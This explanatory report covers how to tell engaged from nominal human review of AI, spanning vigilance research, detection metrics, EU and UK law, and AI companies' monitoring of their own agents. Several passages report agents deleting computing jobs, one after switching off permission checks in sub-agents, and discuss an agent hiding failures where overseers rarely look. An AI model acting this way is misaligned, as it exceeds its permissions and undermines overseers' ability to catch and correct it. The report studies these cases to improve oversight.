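# Measuring whether human overseers of AI are engaged or only nominally present

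## What an overseer of AI does, and when the role is only nominal

Human oversight of AI means putting a person, called the overseer or reviewer, in a position to check what an AI system produces or does, and to reject, change or stop it. Hospitals, insurers, public agencies and software companies deploy AI on the condition that it has an overseer, and the European Union's AI Act legally requires oversight of high-risk systems. Oversight is useful only if the review is engaged, meaning that the reviewer's decision depends on the content of the case, so that they are more likely to reject a bad case than a good one. The review is nominal, and the reviewer a rubber stamp, if they approve cases almost regardless of content.

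Suppose a software developer works with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on her computer. Before many of those commands, the agent stops and asks for her approval in a permission prompt. By mid-afternoon she has rightly approved forty-nine requests to run tests, list folders or install packages. The fiftieth request, shown in the same box with the same two buttons, is to delete a folder that holds the only copy of a customer's data. To be useful as a safeguard, she has to treat this request differently, and there is reason to doubt that she will. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

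### The reviewer's job and what it requires

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to work out what a reviewer like her is for. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), defines human oversight as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. Under this definition, the developer monitors by reading the command and knowing what the folder holds, and intervenes by refusing the command, so clicking alone does not count as either.

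Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built a framework on the seminar's discussions. In their account, oversight is deliberate, because an organisation has to assign and train people for it, and it is often shared among several people. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so hours of careful reading don't count unless they change what happens. They also separate a task layer, where the AI and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. In their hospital example, a radiologist who reads brain scans with an AI tool belongs to the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. The developer belongs to both layers, because she wants the feature finished and is also responsible for checking how the agent finishes it.

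The record a reviewer leaves depends on whether the process can run without her. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a person "in the loop" to a gate, because no output takes effect without her contribution. They compare a person "on the loop" to a switch, because the process runs by itself and she can stop or redirect it. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, while a short window for a veto is a switch. A reviewer in the loop leaves a decision for every case, though she may have made it without considering the case, whereas a reviewer on the loop leaves a record only when she intervenes. If she leaves no record, she may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or she may not have been watching. Baum and Laux add that neither position amounts to effective oversight by itself.

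Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else it takes. On their definition an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies to choose well. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
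- *Self-control*: she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through with it. A job so dull that a normal person's mind must wander defeats this condition.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, a company cannot make a reviewer responsible for bad approvals merely by putting her name on them. The conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough in a given setting. The definition also doesn't include a test of whether a particular reviewer still has self-control at her fiftieth prompt.

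### Why attention fails

People had trouble overseeing machines that are usually right long before AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred. She argued that skills decay without use, so the operator is out of practice when something goes wrong and the task is hardest. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Monitoring is also difficult because the operator must judge whether the computer is working properly, even though it was installed to do the job better than the operator can. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.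 Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, whose intermediate steps arrive faster than users can meaningfully review them.

Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She drew on the laboratory work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had people watch a display for rare, brief signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of such research, supports the milder claim that detection declines seriously but people still notice many signals. In three sets of results that it reproduces from different laboratories, people detected between roughly 67% and 85% of signals at the start, and between just over 50% and about 75% at the end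 of watches lasting up to two hours. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that an employer who only reminds overseers to review carefully may do little to keep them attentive.

Unlike the flashes in these experiments, a permission prompt stays on the screen until the developer answers it, so she cannot miss it. But she reads the prompts less carefully after many similar requests. This decline is called approval fatigue, and it makes the number of requests a safety concern. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two automated guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that refers five hundred. The first reviewer still reads each request, while the second approves a malicious action in the middle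 of the stream. The illustration comes from a modelling exercise with no human reviewers, but the fall in Anthropic's testers' performance suggests the same effect.

Rare bad cases are also harder to catch. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their share well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

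Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, some of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error.

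The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so too much faith in the aid does not explain the result. They did better overall with the aid than without it, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, but the aid made them do worse in the few cases where they needed to overrule it.

A developer in the middle of a project is especially prone to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

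### Three failures behind one log entry

Suppose that the developer approves the deletion. The log gains one line, "approved", and several quite different histories fit it.

She may have clicked without looking, from habit or because she was thinking about the feature. In that case, she lacked what Sterz and colleagues call self-control or, if she had stopped caring, fitting intentions.

An overseer may look at an AI's work without being able to judge it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal, and participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution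 at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many of those who failed had run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. Success rose with self-rated skill in Python, from about 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success. These participants seem to have lacked epistemic access, at least in part, and a log full of activity would not have revealed this.

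The reviewer may instead have judged correctly but had no power to act. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or making a decision that the workplace ignores by default. Less extreme arrangements can have a similar effect. For example, they suggest that a reviewer who must file a report for every rejection may let an output stand because she doubts she could justify overruling it.

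The remedy depends on why the reviewer fails. Fewer prompts and more breaks may help a reviewer who has stopped looking, but they do not help one who cannot read the code, and training does not help one who lacks authority. Anyone who measures oversight therefore needs to find out why bad cases get through as well as how many do.

### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

Counting how many get through requires knowing which cases were bad, something an approval log does not contain. With that knowledge, every review has one of four outcomes. The reviewer catches a bad case or misses it, and she passes a good case or wrongly rejects it, which is a false alarm. The detection rate *D* is the share of bad cases that she rejects. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of good cases that she rejects. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that are in fact bad. The approval rate, the figure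 that organisations can most easily collect, mixes all of these:

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*]

When *b* is small, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer approves good cases and hardly at all on whether she catches bad ones.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around tasks such as watching radar, supplies a better index. The sensitivity index is

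d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer rejects good and bad cases equally often, which is nominal review in its pure form. A second quantity, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study whose overseers were themselves language models, defines the criterion as the amount of evidence of a problem that an overseer requires before rejecting, and the definition suits people equally well. A higher c means a greater reluctance to reject.

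Suppose three reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 20 are bad, a base rate of 2%. Ana reads the requests. Ben rejects one in twenty at random. Carla also reads the requests, but rejects one only when she is nearly certain it is bad.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases rejected, of 20 | 16 | 1 | 10 |
| Good cases rejected, of 980 | 34 | 49 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% | 98.6% |
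| Detection rate | 80% | 5% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.5% | 5% | 0.4% |
| d′ | 2.66 | 0 | 2.65 |
| c | 0.49 | 1.64 | 1.32 |

Ana and Ben have the same approval rate, but only Ana is reviewing the cases. Carla approves more than Ben does and would look worse in an approval log, yet she can tell good cases from bad as well as Ana can. About two in three of Ana's rejections are wrong (34 of 50) because good cases are so plentiful. A manager who examined only her rejections might well conclude that she was obstructive.

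The difference between Ana and Carla resembles what happens to people when targets become rare. In studies that *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* surveys, low prevalence reduced both hits and false alarms because searchers grew more reluctant to report a target. A reviewer's detection rate can therefore fall because she has adopted a stricter criterion for flagging cases, even if she can still tell good cases from bad as well as before. It can also fall because she stops paying attention for stretches. According to *The vigilance decrement*, such gaps are hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Ana's detection rate is also based on only twenty bad cases, so a few lucky or unlucky calls would noticeably change her d′.

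### Two parties who can distort a measure

Reviewers have reason to look diligent, particularly when their employer is measuring it. Bainbridge described an early instance in which plants tried to make operators pay attention by having them keep a written log of readings. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review times and overrides and planting known errors, but they caution that such monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. A reviewer who knows that fast approvals attract attention can wait ten seconds before clicking. If managers want to see rejections, she can refuse a few harmless requests, and they would mistake Ben's 49 false alarms for vigilance.

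The AI system under review can also affect the quality of oversight, because it often writes the plan, summary or explanation on which the reviewer relies. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Tired reviewers approve fluent rationales and simplified plans, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success and train on them, and the system comes to produce more of whatever is easy to approve. They also suggest that an agent might predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine its failures to those areas. Their position paper does not measure how often either happens. But if the loop does operate, a rising approval rate could reflect a better agent, a more tired reviewer, or an agent that has become better at obtaining approval.

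## What has to be shown: legal and practical tests of real review

An organisation that says a person reviews its AI may have to prove it to a regulator or a court, and what it has to prove depends on which law applies. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart restrict automated decisions about individuals. These laws mostly require conditions under which a person could review well, and an outsider can check many of those conditions. None of the laws requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' detection rate.

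### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do five things. The right-hand column lists ways an outsider might check each.

| The overseer must be able to | A possible check |
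|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | She can describe the kinds of case that it tends to get wrong |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She rejects wrong recommendations, including plausible ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | She can explain what a given score or warning means for a sample case |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | A trial rejection takes effect |
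| Interrupt it safely | The system halts when she presses the stop button in a drill |

Over-reliance is the hardest of these to address. The article requires that overseers can stay alert to the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which it calls automation bias. A provider could point to a warning in the manual or a training module, but awareness does not guarantee independent judgement. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, yet often followed it when their instruments contradicted it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses how difficult the awareness requirement is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, usually decides how many cases a reviewer must get through in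 an hour.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. An auditor could look for two records and ask whether either person saw the other's answer before giving their own. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

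These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

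### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which is already in force, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Baum and Laux point out that the only question under this wording is whether a human was present in the decision chain. A reviewer who approves everything could satisfy Article 22, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act also requires the reviewer to be effective.

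Regulators and courts have interpreted "solely" more strictly than that. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies an automated result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan. A bank then decided whether to lend. Under this ruling, how closely the bank's decisions follow the score matters more than whether an employee signed them. An auditor could measure how often a low score leads to refusal, but a high rate wouldn't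 show whether the review was real, because a careful employee would also agree with a score that was usually right. Loans approved despite a low score may be more informative, if something in the applicant's file explains the approval.

In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The ruling suggests that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers did, and that showing it has a review team is not enough.

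The Dutch data protection authority consulted in 2025 on guidance about meaningful human intervention. It has since fined Uber 825 million euros over automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, and the authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Xinhua describes the human review as inadequate, whereas Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, reports that there was none. If Rijo is right, the decision does little to settle how much review is enough.

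Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including one that the campaign group EDRi saw as weakening the article. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

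### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes them as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British company whose reviewers approve outputs without examining them may therefore still be acting lawfully, but it must treat its decisions as automated and provide the required safeguards.

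The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data behind the decision. An auditor can check the timing by comparing when she decided with when the decision took effect, and can check her authority by tracing what happened to past rejections. A short test on sample cases would show whether she understands the system, and the review screen would show whether she had the relevant data in front of her.

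These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot-checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A person who only designed the system or typed in the data does not count as involved. The organisation should record how the human took part.

One of the ICO's examples shows the limits of such a record. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who issued a warning after every flag could leave much the same paperwork, and the example does not show whether this manager ever decides against one, for instance because the clock was faulty or the employee had permission to arrive late.

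The guidance is not yet final. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Presence, authority, competence and results

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, comes closest to asking for results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and as effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation.

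Two of its British cases show why presence and formal authority are not enough. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how it applied the algorithm. Police officers in Durham had that power over a tool that classed suspects by risk of reoffending, but they frequently followed it. The EDPS recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer presume that the system is deciding by itself and organise oversight accordingly.

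| | Presence | Authority | Competence | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | An assigned overseer, though not for every output | Power to override and stop | Understanding of the system and its output | Oversight must be effective, but there is no threshold |
| GDPR, Article 22, on its wording | Some human part in the decision | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Article 22, as EU regulators interpret it | More than a token gesture | Power to change the decision | Needed | Actual influence on the decision |
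| UK law, with the ICO's draft guidance | In every significant decision | Discretion to alter the decision | Training and qualifications | Actual impact on the outcome |
| EDPS paper (not law) | Active involvement | Power to intervene | Enough expertise to challenge the system | Better decisions and less harm |

A reviewer can meet the "impact on the outcome" requirement by deciding at random. Ben rejects one request in twenty at random, so he stops 50 of his 1,000 requests that would have gone through without him. To exclude reviewers like him, an organisation has to compare their decisions with the right answers, and only the EDPS's definitions clearly imply such a comparison.

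### Checklists or tests

How an auditor should establish compliance is still disputed. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe ways to assess compliance with Article 14 that range from checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor might confirm that there is a stop button, that the overseer has had adequate training and that someone has told her about over-reliance. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

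Checklists are cheap, auditors already know how to use them, and they give a small company some idea of what it has to do. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that a company could justify in hindsight whatever it had done. But a company can meet every item on a list while its review is useless. Ana caught 16 of her 20 bad requests and Ben caught one, yet both could have the same desk, training certificate and stop button. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because there is no natural limit to the skills, shift lengths and other details it might cover.

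An empirical test would distinguish Ana from Ben. The EDPS paper describes a similar test from 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced readers and beginners, a problem that a checklist of qualifications would probably have missed.

The main objection to such tests is the resources they require. They need people who can design and interpret studies, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another, or in the same hospital after a software update or a change of staff. They also need many bad cases. With only twenty, the 95% confidence interval for Ana's detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. Her employer would need around 246 bad cases to estimate a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points. At a base rate of 2%, finding that many would mean establishing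 the right answer to about 12,300 real requests.

Some harms also lack an agreed right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. This also makes checklists harder to use, because an auditor cannot easily check whether an overseer recognises unfairness.

One proposal is to combine the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That would save money, but it could miss nominal review in a well-documented office, where the checklist gives a clear result. It seems better to base the decision to test on the possible harm, and to test again after a major change to the system or the workload. The checklist remains useful for finding arrangements that cannot work, such as an override that has no effect, before anyone pays for a study.

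### A practical standard in three steps

An organisation can reasonably say that a person reviews its AI if it can show that the reviewer could have decided otherwise, that she looked at the case, and that she decides differently on bad cases than on good ones. This standard draws on the legal texts, but it can also be used where those laws probably do not apply, such as when a developer approves her coding agent's commands.

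Evidence that the reviewer could have decided otherwise comes mostly from how the review is set up. The organisation can show that the decision took effect only after her review, that she had the relevant information and that the system carried out her past rejections. It should also find out what discourages her from rejecting a recommendation. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. An access-rights document would not reveal such deterrents, but interviews might, as might a comparison of how much extra work rejections and approvals create.

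The claim that a reviewer did look is about particular cases. Review times, opened files and written reasons are all relevant evidence, and the ICO's requirement to keep a record relates to this claim. A review time too short for anyone to have read the file can be strong evidence that she didn't look. A long review time proves much less, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. Even real scrutiny may not be enough, as with the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who ran checks that could not have exposed the defect.

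To show that a reviewer decides differently on bad cases, an organisation needs cases whose correct answers are known or have been judged independently. It can get these by planting errors, rechecking past decisions or having other people judge the same cases separately. It can rule out a rubber stamp without measuring her detection rate precisely. A reviewer who rejects 5% of cases regardless of content has only about a 1.6% chance of rejecting four or more out of twenty bad ones. Four rejections from someone with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore be fair evidence that she is responding to content. She would still have let sixteen bad cases through. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm they could do, and the organisation should set the detection rate it needs before it sees her score.

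Someone other than the reviewer should run this comparison, particularly if she also does the work under review. For such cases, Baum and Laux recommend a higher-level independent overseer and ways to reveal disagreements between the reviewer's judgement and independent benchmarks. The evidence from the other two steps helps to explain why a reviewer fails. If she passes, she must have been looking, but the organisation still has to confirm that her rejections take effect.

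## Counting what reaches a reviewer and how often it is approved

A reviewer cannot reject a case she never sees, so an organisation needs to know its coverage, the share of cases that reach a person, before it measures how that person decides. If a filter sends a reviewer half of the bad cases and she rejects 80% of those, the process stops only 40% of all bad cases. Her detection rate, measured on the cases she received, would still be 80%.

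### What people see of AI companies' own agents

AI companies use large numbers of agents for their own research and engineering. Other AI models, called monitors, read the records of this work (transcripts or trajectories) and flag those that look harmful. People then read some of the flagged records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compiles the companies' published figures.

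Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore review between one in two million and one in a million of all transcripts (0.00005% to 0.0001%). For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues infer that the monitoring system escalated between 1 and 10 in every 100,000 internal coding trajectories for review (0.001% to 0.01%). Because the OpenAI figure counts escalations rather than transcripts people read, it does not show that OpenAI's staff review a larger share than Anthropic's.

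Anthropic's own documents support the figure of 50. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it manually reviewed "on the order of 50 trajectories per week". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later risk report, the figure was still about 50 in August. This suggests that the number depends on how much time researchers have, rather than on how much suspicious activity there is. Pistillo and colleagues take the number of flags from the same August report and from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes agent oversight as one of three things for the public to track.

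OpenAI also relies on automation to decide what its staff see. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers that come before any human response: probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation.

Reviewing one transcript in a million could be adequate if the monitors reliably passed on the dangerous ones. Anthropic's April update gives some reason to doubt that they do. A second automated stage discarded 95% of what one monitor flagged, and a summarising tool then sent a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher by this route, probably because the second stage focused on more serious kinds of risk. Anthropic acknowledged that it would have liked the system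 to report them.

Monitoring also covered some traffic much more thoroughly than the rest. In April, the monitor that processed both prompts and responses sampled 25% of actions from the most common agent set-ups. Because most transcripts contain many actions, this covered the majority of prompts from those set-ups. The monitor sampled only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic.

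Some activity escaped the monitors. According to the August commentary, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. The published shares do not include activity like this. As Pistillo and colleagues point out, Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring "most" of its deployment settings.

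A transcript that reaches a person usually arrives after the agent has acted. Anthropic almost always reviews transcripts within a week of the activity, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. Pistillo and colleagues consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewing 50 a week would take 100 weeks, though reviewers could presumably work faster in an emergency.

Asking people to look at more cases would raise coverage but could lower the detection rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, predicts that when an AI takes a great many actions, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample than by approving every action, provided the actions are reversible and stay within agreed limits. The article is conceptual and reports no experiment, but its prediction fits what happened with Anthropic's paid testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands after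 fifty prompts than at the start.

### Code merged without a second reader

Software teams traditionally have a colleague check new code before it goes into use. Agents now write code faster than people can check it, and according to The Decoder, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Outsiders can count how often this check happens in public code repositories. An agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it.

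Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 merged, agent-written pull requests from May and June 2026. Their repositories belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, a rough sign of interest from other users. Of these pull requests, 44.3% had no human reviewer other than the author. If the 230 are a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 51%. The share with a human reviewer was 87.5% for Cursor, 78.3% for GitHub Copilot and 33.3% for Claude Code. These shares are rough because the 230 requests are split among six agents, and they may reflect who uses each agent more than the agent itself.

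The count of independent reviewers can mislead because it excludes a developer who works alone, even if she read every line of her agent's code before merging it, but includes a colleague who clicked "approve" without opening the file. Amplifying also covers only public repositories and misses agents that work through a developer's own account and leave no signature.

Amplifying's data on Claude Code show why reviews should be counted before approvals. About 91.5% of the agent's pull requests were merged, but two thirds of the merged requests in the review sample had no independent reviewer, so the merge rate can't be read as an approval rate. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means the agent is merging its own work without anyone's sign-off.

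### What the approval rate can show

Where a person decides every case, the approval rate is easy to collect. In the formula given earlier, 1 − [*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*], the reviewer's detection rate *D* affects only the term *b* × *D*, where *b* is the base rate of bad cases. If the false-alarm rate *F* stays the same, a reviewer who catches every bad case therefore has an approval rate only *b* lower than one who catches none.

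Suppose that 2 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The table compares three reviewers. The first two each wrongly reject 2.8% of the harmless requests, or about 28, but the first also catches both harmful requests while the second catches neither. The third rejects 3% of all requests at random.

| | Harmful requests rejected, of 2 | Harmless requests rejected, of 998 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
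| Catches both | 2 | 28 | 97.0% |
| Catches neither | 0 | 28 | 97.2% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.06 on average | 29.94 on average | 97.0% |

The random reviewer has the same approval rate as the perfect detector, yet will miss both harmful requests about 94% of the time.

In practice, a manager wouldn't notice even the difference between approval rates of 97.0% and 97.2%. Chance alone would typically change the number of harmless requests a reviewer rejects by about five from one batch of 1,000 to the next. The manager would need roughly 110,000 decisions from each of two reviewers to have an 80% chance of telling their rates apart. Even then, she wouldn't know whether the lower rate came from catching harmful requests or from rejecting slightly more harmless ones.

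The approval rate does set an upper limit on detection, because a reviewer cannot have caught more bad cases than she rejected in total. If *R* is the share of all cases she rejects, then *D* can be at most *R* / *b*. A reviewer who rejects 1% of cases when 5% are bad has caught at most a fifth of the bad ones. Ghanem applies this reasoning to the extreme case and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing.

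That conclusion requires enough cases. If an average of 2 in 1,000 requests are harmful, a batch of 1,000 has about a 13.5% chance of containing none, in which case approving everything would be correct. For 3,000 requests, the chance falls to about 0.25%.

The limit doesn't help when the rejection rate is high, because a reviewer can reject many cases and still miss all the bad ones. A low rejection rate also doesn't prove much if bad cases are rare, which is one reason to be cautious about the high approval rates in Claude Code's permission logs.

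### Override rates in public administration

Officials who work with an algorithm often receive a score or category rather than a request for approval, and the usual statistic is the override rate, or how often they change that output. Published override rates for three European tools are all low, but none came with a figure for how often officials changed incorrect outputs.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A clerk entered the person's answers, the system assigned a profile, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed 0.58% of profiles. This figure was an administrative count, and there was no measured rate of wrong profiles to compare it with. It could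 also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who thought a profile unsuitable could have changed an answer instead, which might have produced a different profile without a recorded override.

Spanish police used a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence to women who had reported a partner or former partner. Officers completed a form and the system proposed a risk level, which they could raise but not lower. In a 2022 external audit conducted without access to the system's internal data, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the proposed level in about 95% of cases.

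More was known about VioGén's errors than about the Polish tool's. Researchers had tested how well its risk levels predicted further violence. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These figures don't give an error rate, because they leave out the women with low ratings who came to no further harm. They also don't show how often officers raised a level that was too low.

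RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, and prison professionals can alter the rating. A 2021 investigation by the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that they altered 3.2% of ratings. Researchers had compared the tool's ratings with later reoffending, but such a comparison does not show whether the professionals altered the right ones.

Errors in risk scores are difficult to count because the decision can change the outcome. If police protect a woman rated as high risk and no violence follows, the rating may have been too high or the protection may have worked. A single outcome also rarely shows whether an estimate was wrong. A prisoner with an estimated 10% risk of reoffending may reoffend even if the estimate was right.

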